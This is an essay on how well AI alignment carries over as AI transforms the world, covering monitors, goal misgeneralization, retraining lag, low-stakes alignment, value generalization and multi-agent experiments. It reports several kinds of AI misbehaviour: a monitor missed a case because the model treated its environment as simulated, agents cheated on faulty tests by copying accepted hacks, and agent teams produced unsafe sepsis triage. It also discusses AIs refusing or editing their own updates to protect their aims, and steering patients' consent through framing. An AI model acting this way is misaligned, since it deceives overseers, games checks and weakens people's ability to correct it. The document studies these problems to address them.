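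Monitors can catch some failures. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught the behaviour in its security incidents. It tested them on incidents it already knew about, so they may do less well on others. Other monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

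The game CoinRun is a simple test of asking for help. By the end of training, the agent collected the coin in about 95% of levels. It still picked up some coins after researchers moved them, because many lie on the way to the right-hand wall. In the version of the game that *CoinRun* (2023) describes, an ordinary agent got the moved coin in about 59% of levels, only 3.63 percentage points more than a baseline policy that just moves right. Its skill at avoiding monsters could explain that advantage.

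Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let such an agent hand over individual moves to an expert, a second agent trained with moved coins. In some versions, the agent asked for help when it was unsure which action to take. In others, it asked when a separate detector flagged the screen, or the agent's internal representation of it, as unusual. Every version did better than the agent did without help. But for the same amount of help, asking at random moments beat all the methods based on the agent's uncertainty and did about as well as the detectors.

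The uncertain agent mostly asked for help after it had passed the coin and reached the wall. It rarely asked when it came to a coin in the middle of a level, even though the coin's position was the only thing that had changed.

To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the altered levels to decide when to call the expert. The first, which received the screen image, called for help 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. The second received only the original agent's internal representation, and called for help less often with a coin present (6.1%) than without one (13.4%). It had learned to call for help near ledges, where coins often were. The original agent had probably never learned to represent the coin, because running right had always been enough.

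This is a serious problem for any method that relies on a system to detect when its situation is unfamiliar. If the system had no need to track a feature during training, it may not detect when that feature changes.

In a follow-up that Plaut reports, the expert took over for the rest of the level once the agent asked for help. Two simple methods worked best: asking when even the agent's preferred action had a low probability, and asking with a fixed chance at every step. More elaborate detectors did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to call the expert.

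Asking for help with a fixed chance at each step works because successful agents finish early. If the chance is 1%, an agent that reaches the coin in 50 steps has about a 39% chance of having asked, while one still stuck after 500 steps has a chance of over 99%. In effect, the agent asks for help when the task takes too long. That is sensible in CoinRun, where standing at the wall does no harm, but if reaching the wall caused irreversible harm, most of the requests would come too late.

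*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a benchmark for the same decision in several kinds of environment. The agent trains without an expert, so it has to judge when to hand over control in conditions that are new to it.

Language models look more promising, partly because they can read instructions about caution. Plaut describes an experiment with 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with software tools. When an added instruction listed circumstances in which the model must quit, such as when it could not rule out bad consequences, average safety rose by 0.40 and average helpfulness fell by only 0.03, on scales from 0 to 3. Merely mentioning that the model could quit raised safety by 0.17. The experiment did not test a general reminder to be safe, so the option of quitting may not have caused all of the gain.

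### What a mentor has to know

Plaut also has a theorem about asking for help when some mistakes are permanent. He illustrates the difficulty with an agent that must choose between two actions, one leading to heaven forever and the other to hell forever. Trial and error is useless here, because by the time the agent learns which action was right, it can't go back. The problem is solved if the agent can ask a mentor who knows the answer.

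Plaut and colleagues prove that as an agent with a mentor takes more steps, both its average shortfall relative to the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks for help can shrink towards zero. For instance, if the number of questions grew with the square root of the number of steps, an agent would ask 100 questions in 10,000 steps but only 1,000 in a million.

The theorem assumes that the agent can measure exactly how far a situation is from those it has seen, and that what it learned in one situation holds approximately in similar ones. CoinRun casts doubt on the first assumption. The second can fail when a small difference has large effects. For example, one more step in a chemical process can turn a harmless product into a poison.

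Success is also measured against the mentor's performance. If an AI invents something that no person understands, the mentor may know no better than the AI what to do with it. The mentor can still tell the AI to wait, which may be good advice, and consult other people. But while they deliberate, the AI is not learning the right action from anyone.

Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent without a mentor can learn when to act and when to hold back. Their proof assumes that rewards don't drop suddenly as situations become less familiar, and that each situation arises independently of the others. Self-induced novelty violates the independence assumption because the agent's actions affect which situations it faces later.

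Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would avoid asking for help. He intends his approach as part of training in which developers make the agent uncertain about its objective, so that it has a reason to ask. He also leaves out harms that arise when many individually safe agents interact, so his approach would not cover the hypothetical town in which every AI did its job well.

### How far retraining falls behind

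If a system handles something new badly, developers can add the case to its training. This is how Christiano's breeders keep up. The retraining lag is the time between a change in the world and the use of a model trained on that change.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 2% of the cases a system handles become unfamiliar each month. Developers collect data for a new version every three months, and each version then takes two months to train, test and release. Users wait between two and five months for a version trained on a given change, depending on how soon after the change developers next collect data. Just before each release, the model in use is therefore up to five months behind, and up to 10% of its cases are unfamiliar.

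Now suppose that AI speeds up the changes, so that the monthly rate doubles every four months:

| Time from now | Cases becoming unfamiliar each month | Unfamiliar cases with a five-month lag | Longest lag that keeps the figure at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2% | 10% | 5 months |
| 4 months | 4% | 20% | 2.5 months |
| 8 months | 8% | 40% | about 38 days |
| 12 months | 16% | about 80% | about 19 days |

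Each row assumes that the monthly rate is steady and that each month's changes affect different cases. If the changes fell on cases at random, some cases would change more than once, and the last total would be about 58% instead of 80%. Either way, if developers kept to their schedule, the model's training would go from covering most of its environment to covering less than half of it.

A system may still handle an unfamiliar case properly. If it did so nine times out of ten, it would fail in 1% of all cases at the start and 8% a year later. How far good behaviour extends without new training therefore matters as much as the lag.

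AI might speed up retraining too, since it can write training code, generate examples and run tests. Carlsmith expects it to do much of the work of studying AI behaviour. If AI shortened the lag as fast as it sped up the changes, the share of unfamiliar cases would stay at 10%. But part of the lag is waiting for results. A developer can't learn in 19 days whether a new kind of ten-year loan was a good idea. Another part is safety testing, which a company in a hurry might cut to release a new version sooner, though it would then understand that version less well.

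Some learning might not need new rewards. *CoinRun* also reports that an agent kept learning in levels with moved coins, without any reward information there, and generalized to the right goal. A system that could do this more widely would adapt before people had judged each new case. It would still need some sign of what its designers meant, and most distinctions are less clear than the one between a coin and a wall.

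New training can also damage behaviour that used to be good. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes a language model that could answer according to either of two policies. When researchers rewarded it on one set of questions, its accuracy rose on that set and fell to 0% on another, although the underlying questions were identical. The model still had the ability to answer, but it had switched entirely to the policy that suited the rewarded set. The researchers constructed this case deliberately, so it doesn't show how often ordinary retraining goes wrong. But developers who fix a new problem must check old situations again, which takes time.

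Convergence theorems don't remove the difficulty. A guarantee that repeated retraining will eventually settle is of limited use if the harm happens first.

### When mistakes can be undone

A delay in retraining matters less if people can repair whatever goes wrong in the meantime. In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions and mainly about its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Developers then don't have to anticipate difficult decisions. They can train on the ones that arise, accept some bad behaviour after each change, and rely on the system to adapt.

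The formal version has three quantities. Let $T$ be the number of decisions the system makes, and $k$ the number it makes before developers can train on an earlier one. Let $\rho$ be the most that a single decision can matter, assuming the system behaves well afterwards. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a fully aligned system, to the order of

$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}.$$

Because the square root of $T$ grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per decision shrinks as the system continues. For 10,000 decisions with a lag of 10, the bound on total loss is $1{,}000\rho$, ignoring any constant factor. If $\rho$, the most that one decision can lose, is a millionth of everything at stake, the total loss is at most 0.1%. But if $\rho$ is a hundredth, the bound is ten times everything at stake and provides no guarantee.

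The argument depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that something like this bound holds for neural networks. Mathematicians can prove a bound of this form when the loss is convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped, but neural networks' losses aren't convex, and Christiano argues for the extension only informally. The second is that developers have a good measure of whether each decision was right. One reader of the post later judged that existing techniques have more or less solved the low-stakes problem, but others might doubt this because people still reward chatbots for flattering them.

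AI that changes its own conditions can raise both $k$ and $\rho$. Since $k$ counts decisions, a system that becomes ten times as busy makes ten times as many during the same five-month lag. Discoveries can raise $\rho$ by making some decisions permanent. If a shop agent sells tungsten cubes too cheaply, it loses a little money and its owner can correct the mistake the next day, but an agent that publishes a working attack on a common cipher can't undo the publication. The same model could therefore be in a low-stakes situation when running a shop and a high-stakes one when doing cryptography research.

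The condition also requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. A system that could do either might prevent the next round of retraining, which the argument depends on.

Christiano imagines a low-stakes world with so many safeguards that any large change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI could still do enormous harm there if people didn't understand the pieces, because retraining corrects only the mistakes that people recognise. For example, each loan or hiring decision might be easy to reverse by itself, but people might not object to any of them until together they had changed who holds power.

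### The dangerous options a system actually meets

An AI system has to behave well the first time it faces a situation where a mistake could be permanent. Carlsmith considers this the central difficulty in controlling an AI's motives. Developers can train and test the system only in situations safe enough for testing, but they need it to reject catastrophic options in situations that are not. They cannot safely observe what it would do with a real chance to take over, because they would have to give it that chance.

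He doesn't think this is hopeless. A person can be confident that a good friend wouldn't kill them, even if the friend has never had the opportunity. Engineers landed people on the moon without being able to practise the whole mission there first. A system has to be safe only on the dangerous options it will meet, as he also argued in his reply to Yudkowsky and Soares.

This makes the task much smaller, particularly if developers can keep most dangerous options out of reach. For example, a system with no access to a laboratory doesn't need to be trustworthy with one. But Carlsmith also points out that each move to a new set of dangerous options is another first try. Suppose a system has a 99% chance of behaving well on each move, and the chances are independent. The probability that it behaves well every time is about 90% over ten moves and about 37% over 100.

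Treating each dangerous option as an independent risk is probably too pessimistic, because a system that has turned down several is more likely to have motives that will make it turn down the next. It may also help its developers prepare. Its earlier refusals are less informative if the next option is very different, or if it refused only because it expected a better chance to misbehave later.

Developers can usually decide when to release a model or give it access to a laboratory, so they can prepare for those changes. If a model discovers a dangerous option while it is already in use, their first try at keeping it safe with that option available begins as soon as it makes the discovery, whether or not they are ready.

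## Whether good aims survive in a world AI has changed

Developers may not need to predict a discovery to prepare a system for it. Most people don't know how to make a deadlier plague, but they know they don't want anyone to make one. An AI that had learned this preference and acted on it would reject a recipe for such a plague if it found one, even if nobody had imagined that recipe during training.

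### Judging what nobody can yet make

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues that learned values should generalize further than abilities. Reward models, which score a system's outputs, are often a small addition to a large model that handles the harder processing, and they still work well. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can get it. People also write so much about their values that a language model learns them while learning to predict text. A system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad, but uncertainty about how to achieve something has no such easy remedy.

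These are good reasons to expect AI to understand what people want, but it also has to act on that understanding. Millidge admits not fully knowing how to instil values in a system that combines planning with learned habits, and accepts that a system trained hard against a reward model may find outputs that the reward model wrongly scores highly. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that the bias towards simple solutions in neural network training helps ability carry over to new situations more than it helps good conduct carry over.

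Judging an outcome is also easier than judging an action. In the 1930s, chlorofluorocarbons made home refrigerators safer by replacing toxic gases. About forty years later, chemists worked out that these compounds destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Anyone in 1930 would have objected to losing the ozone layer, but nobody had predicted the loss. An AI system's good values protect people only as far as the system can foresee the results of its actions, or is cautious where it can't.

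Some early evidence suggests that trained-in good behaviour weakens as situations become less like the training material. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compares training a model on aligned documents with training it on misaligned ones, at a stage between its general training and the final adjustments. The choice of documents affected behaviour in tests that resembled the training material. The difference shrank as the tests became less similar, and the two versions scored about the same in more realistic chat and agent tests. The study covered one model and one method, and OpenAI hopes that other kinds of alignment midtraining will generalize better.

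Language models can already give sensible opinions about strange imaginary inventions. Byrnes argues in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) that such inventions are not really outside the training data, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. Byrnes's example of a truly unfamiliar world is ours as seen by an ancient Egyptian. One reader wondered whether people would judge such a world any better than AI would, since an Egyptian would probably disapprove of our failure to worship Ra.

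### Three reasons for optimism, and a fourth option

In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes accepts that a firm motive to be helpful could guide a system through a wide range of situations. He doubts that the motive would stay firm while the system kept finding new ideas and building on them, because each round can change the system's options and the concepts it thinks with. He considers three reasons why this might turn out well.

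One argument that good aims will survive is that people will take part in every round of discovery and can say what they think of each result. Byrnes objects that people have this role because models can't yet select and accumulate ideas well by themselves, and that developers will eventually build systems that can. He also objects to plans to prepare for those systems by using AI to make safety research ten times faster, because he thinks that speedup would require having such systems already. People might have little part, for example, in an AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Lean could still check that proof, but no program can check whether people would approve of an invention.

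Another reason for optimism is that an obedient system may stay obedient. It might use all its inventiveness to choose a site for a solar cell factory and none to find new ways of satisfying its own drives. People use their inventiveness for both. A liking for beautiful views once led them to climb hills, and some now satisfy it with video games. Byrnes doesn't know how developers would restrict an AI's inventiveness to its assigned tasks, though he considers the situation neither hopeless nor safe by default.

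He adds that obedience may not be enough for a good future. For example, governments fund research on dangerous viruses. He thinks the risks of this research far outweigh its benefits, but an obedient AI would help with it. An AI that talked governments out of it would be using its own judgement about what is wise. Millidge's argument is about learning what people prefer, so it gives little reason to trust that judgement.

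Developers might also do better than Ev by finding a concept such as human flourishing inside a model and making it a permanent goal. Ev never did the equivalent, which would have been to give humans a wish for genetic fitness. Byrnes answers that the goal would have to last through any number of new ideas without later correction, and that human history can't show whether it would, because Ev never tried this. A reader of his post pointed out that models learn from court rulings, philosophy books and millions of personal stories, which together specify human wishes in far more detail than Ev's few drives did. The reader also expected gradual progress to let developers correct each generation of models before the next.

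Byrnes replied that today's models can't settle the matter because they don't yet run the whole loop of discovery. That seems right, but later models might provide better evidence. He expects the change to take longer than a single training run, so developers could study systems that run part of the loop before any system runs all of it. He also expects developers to waste much of that time.

His fourth possibility, which he calls a cop-out, is to endorse the process that shapes an AI's values without knowing what values will result. Nobody knows what the next generation of humans will want, but people are generally happy to leave the future to them. Developers could similarly build AIs with social and moral drives that people approve of, then accept whatever those AIs came to want after learning and reflection.

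The comparison with children is only partly reassuring. Children have the same kind of brain as their parents and take over slowly, while their parents are still there to argue with them. Human drives may not be a safe model for AI either. Byrnes notes that technology has tended to satisfy drives more and more directly, as ice cream and television do. People's most cherished values come from their social instincts, which technology has so far exploited only a little. Convincing virtual friends could exploit them much more, and an AI with similar instincts might have the same weakness.

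### Does original research make a system rethink its aims?

An obedient system is more likely to stay obedient if it can do original research without questioning what it wants. Holden Karnofsky's *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023) records a disagreement about this. Karnofsky and Soares imagined a language model about 1,000 times the size of GPT-3, trained a little further to act exactly like Alice, an AI safety researcher. They agreed that a perfect copy of Alice would be safe, because Alice doesn't do terrible things. But to be useful, the model would have to go beyond anything that Alice or anyone else had done.

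Soares thinks shallow imitation would fail at that point. To work out Alice's next step, the model would need her habits of asking what she is trying to achieve and why, gathering widely useful knowledge, and removing obstacles. Someone who asks why a line of research matters may go on to ask whether the larger aim matters, and may decide they never really cared about that aim.

A system can notice when habits like removing obstacles aren't working, but not when its reluctance to do harm generalizes badly to a new case. The training data may also teach that reluctance only weakly. For example, a model could predict that Alice won't murder strangers for their money without learning that she is kind, because a sensible person who secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips wouldn't do it either.

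Soares was about 85% confident in this view, and Karnofsky thought it possible but much less likely. Karnofsky expected that a realistic amount of training could teach a system to avoid plainly terrible actions. He also thought a system could do excellent research while being stupid in many ways and hardly reflecting.

He suggested evidence that might change each of their minds. Soares should reconsider if AIs trained in roughly the usual way became the main contributors to good papers on AI safety, while showing little sign of reflection. Karnofsky would move towards Soares's view if AIs were fairly often the lead authors of papers as interesting as an average one in *Science* or *Nature*, but produced nothing comparable on safety.

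The mathematical results of late 2026 don't settle whether good aims survive in a world AI has changed. They show that AI can do highly original work, but people had chosen the problems, so the models had little reason to examine their aims. Questions about aims would come up more naturally in research where the goal turns out to be confused. One reader of the *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* describes an AI that tries to achieve some safety property and finds that it is impossible as defined. The AI then reconsiders why it was pursuing the property and how else it could get the same benefit. This is sensible, but it tends to lead to loopholes, which are likely wherever the AI's learned aim differs from the intended one. The reader gave the argument much less weight than Soares did.

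### Refusing an action instead of maximising an outcome

An aim may be easier to preserve if it doesn't have to be exactly right. Carlsmith suggests relying on motives to reject certain actions, as many people do when they refuse to lie. A system with such a motive would refuse to lie now even if refusing meant telling five lies later, because it isn't trying to minimise the number of lies told, whether by itself or by others. It would likewise reject actions that don't follow its instructions, but could still work towards a distant goal when someone told it to.

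Carlsmith compares this with recognising cats. A roughly correct idea of a cat is enough to recognise one in an unusual photograph. Making the most catlike image possible would require a more exact idea, because searching for an extreme would exaggerate any error. Similarly, a system may need only a roughly human concept of honesty to reject a blatant lie.

New options may get around the rule. Suppose a system's rules let through one harmful option in 1,000, and each error is independent. With 10 harmful options, the chance that at least one gets through is about 1%. With 10,000, it is over 99.99%. The system may still not choose any of them, particularly if they don't serve its goals. But a system instructed to make as much money as possible over ten years has a reason to look for profitable options that its rules miss.

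Carlsmith regards this as perhaps the most central difficulty. It would apply even to a system with ideal human virtues if the system had enough ways of gaining power, since some of those ways might break none of its rules. If a rule against lying is too weak, the system will lie when the stakes are high. If the rule is absolute, the system may become obsessed with the smallest chance that something it says counts as a lie. A rule can also stop applying properly when the system adopts a new picture of the world, much as a definition based on Newton's physics might not carry over to quantum mechanics.

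Restricting a system's options would make all of this easier. But Carlsmith accepts that powerful AI's effects on the world could alone put a system in conditions far from those it was trained on, depending on how well developers can keep training it as conditions change.

### Consent after a new invention

A rule against manipulation is useful only if the system can tell what counts as manipulation. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, compares extending a concept to new cases with the work of philosophers, who start from clear judgements about familiar cases, propose a principle, and adjust both until they can apply them to unfamiliar cases. An AI in a changed world would often have to do the same. It would need the ability to extend concepts in ways people would endorse on reflection, and the disposition to use that ability. Carlsmith expects the ability to come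 eventually with general progress, and worries more about the disposition.

There may be no objectively correct way to extend a concept. For instance, people who share a moral outlook can disagree about using pigs in medical experiments. They may still want an AI to reason about such cases as they would.

An invention could also make the concept of consent harder to apply. A patient normally consents to an operation by agreeing beforehand, without pressure and knowing the main risks. Satisfaction afterwards is usually a good sign that the patient did consent. Suppose an AI helps to invent a treatment that permanently ends a person's grief for someone who has died. Everyone who receives it is glad, including people who would have refused it if they had understood it. A system that had learned to recognise consent partly from later approval would classify all of them as having consented.

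Suppose the AI can also predict how patients will respond to different truthful descriptions. If it first describes what they will lose, 30% agree. If it first describes the relief, 80% agree. Assuming that everyone who agrees in the first case would also agree in the second, 30% would accept either way and 20% would refuse either way. For the other 50%, the AI determines the answer by choosing the order, without lying. Asking patients which order they prefer doesn't remove this influence, because the AI can also predict how the wording of that question will affect their answer.

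Carlsmith describes this difficulty when discussing manipulation, which he considers one of the more urgent concepts to get right. Most advanced AIs that people talk to, including those helping with safety research, would be able to manipulate them.

Developers could tell the AI to treat only patients who would agree under any fair description. This would stop it from steering the undecided half, but would deny them a treatment that many might want. Someone would also have to decide which descriptions were fair. A hospital could instead set one wording for all patients. That wording would still influence half of them, but people would have chosen it openly and could change it.

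The example partly supports Millidge, because people can form an opinion about the grief treatment even though nobody can make it. But their opinions would differ, and the AI would have to decide many details that nobody had described to those people.

Subtle judgement matters less for the most dangerous actions. Carlsmith points out that an AI doesn't need sophisticated philosophy to recognise that it shouldn't kill everyone or escape its developers' control. In many unclear cases, it can ask people or make a mistake without doing permanent damage. He would therefore first build AIs that avoid the plain dangers, then use them to help with the finer questions. One reader of his essay objected that people disagree too much about philosophy for most of it to be right. The reader thought developers would have to impose one tradition on everyone or somehow have AI reproduce the whole range, and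 found neither acceptable.

Byrnes argues in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that concepts will extend to new situations less well than people expect. He says people judge whether something counts as human flourishing by their own sense of whether it is good, so the concept seems to them to fit every new case. An AI without human instincts would have only its learned associations, and a new technology might match some of them and conflict with others. The AI might then form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing.

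A reader replied that Claude models already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar moral cases, and that culture has taught people concerns that instinct did not. For most of history, for example, hardly anyone objected to slavery, even while living among slaves. Byrnes agreed that current language models are basically fine, which he attributes mainly to their learning by imitating human data. He expects later systems to depend less on imitation.

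### Systems that protect their own aims

A system might also preserve its aims deliberately. Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted, and an AI could similarly avoid situations it expected to change its desires. He also describes someone years into a project to prevent nuclear war who turns down a drug that would make them content with the world as it is. An AI with long-term goals would usually have the same reason to refuse a change to its desires. It might also be able to protect them more directly, such as by editing the code that updates it.

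An AI with good aims could also change its surroundings to support those aims and help keep its behaviour good. One that valued honesty might keep records that made deception easy to detect, work with honest partners, and ask people to review its decisions.

Designers could build in some of this protection. Byrnes suggests that people learn compassion mainly from others who are physically present, and that their brains don't revise the lesson when nobody is there. This would explain why most people don't gradually learn to cheat absent friends whenever they would benefit. An AI could likewise update certain desires only under conditions its designers trusted. Byrnes's account of the brain is a hypothesis, and one reader thought fear of getting caught explains more of people's good behaviour.

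This assumes that the aims are good before the system begins to protect them. A system with bad aims would have the same reason to protect them, including from its developers. Which aims a system locks in may also depend on accidents, such as the order in which it acquired them.

The system must also be able to identify which situations to avoid. People have long known that cigarettes are addictive, but nobody knows what an unfamiliar technology would do to an AI's aims. The system may also lose business to competitors that accept conditions it refuses. Keeping a desire fixed is not enough if the concept behind it changes. For example, an AI could remain committed to consent and still decide that every patient had consented to the grief treatment.

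### Agents among other agents

Experiments show that other agents can quickly change a model's behavior, even if its developers don't retrain it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems. Each problem had a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

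Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, they could open a file containing their teammates' earlier code, with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A third of agents cheated in the first round, when the file was empty and they had no example to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that any code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

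Rejections and warnings helped to varying degrees. These results come from separate experiments with the same model, gpt-5.6-luna:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An accepted cheat | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning in the chat | 82% |
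| An unlabelled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

The effect of the labels suggests that agents treated acceptance as permission. But many copied even cheats that a reviewer had rejected, so the file may also have given them a new option by showing them a teammate's method that worked.

Most of the effect ended with the conversation. Agents were given a second problem and an empty file. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first file had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%. Vaid also placed one persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On the next problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

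Unlike some models, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

Teams can also do worse than a single agent even when no member cheats. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the test patients, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

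With Claude Mythos Preview, programs caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower when written by a team of one manager and eight programmers than when written by a single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the models tested, so a good result on one task doesn't show that a team will be safe on the next.

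Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole system was safe, and more likely to ignore or explain away any harm they found. Each agent kept to its assigned part, which is usually what people want from an agent. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work, and to appoint a safety lead who could change any part of the program.

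These experiments are very different from a transformed economy. They lasted a few rounds or a single project, so they can't show whether an agent's aims would drift over months of use. The agents had no inventions to deal with, and the researchers controlled the whole setting, which nobody does in a real economy.

Markets might still produce something like the accepted label. If a doubtful sales method made money, other agents could see the profits and copy it, and an auditor would have no single record to correct. In Vaid's experiments, honest agents could warn their teammates because they could tell that the test was faulty, but agents selling a new kind of product might not be able to tell whether a common practice was cheating.
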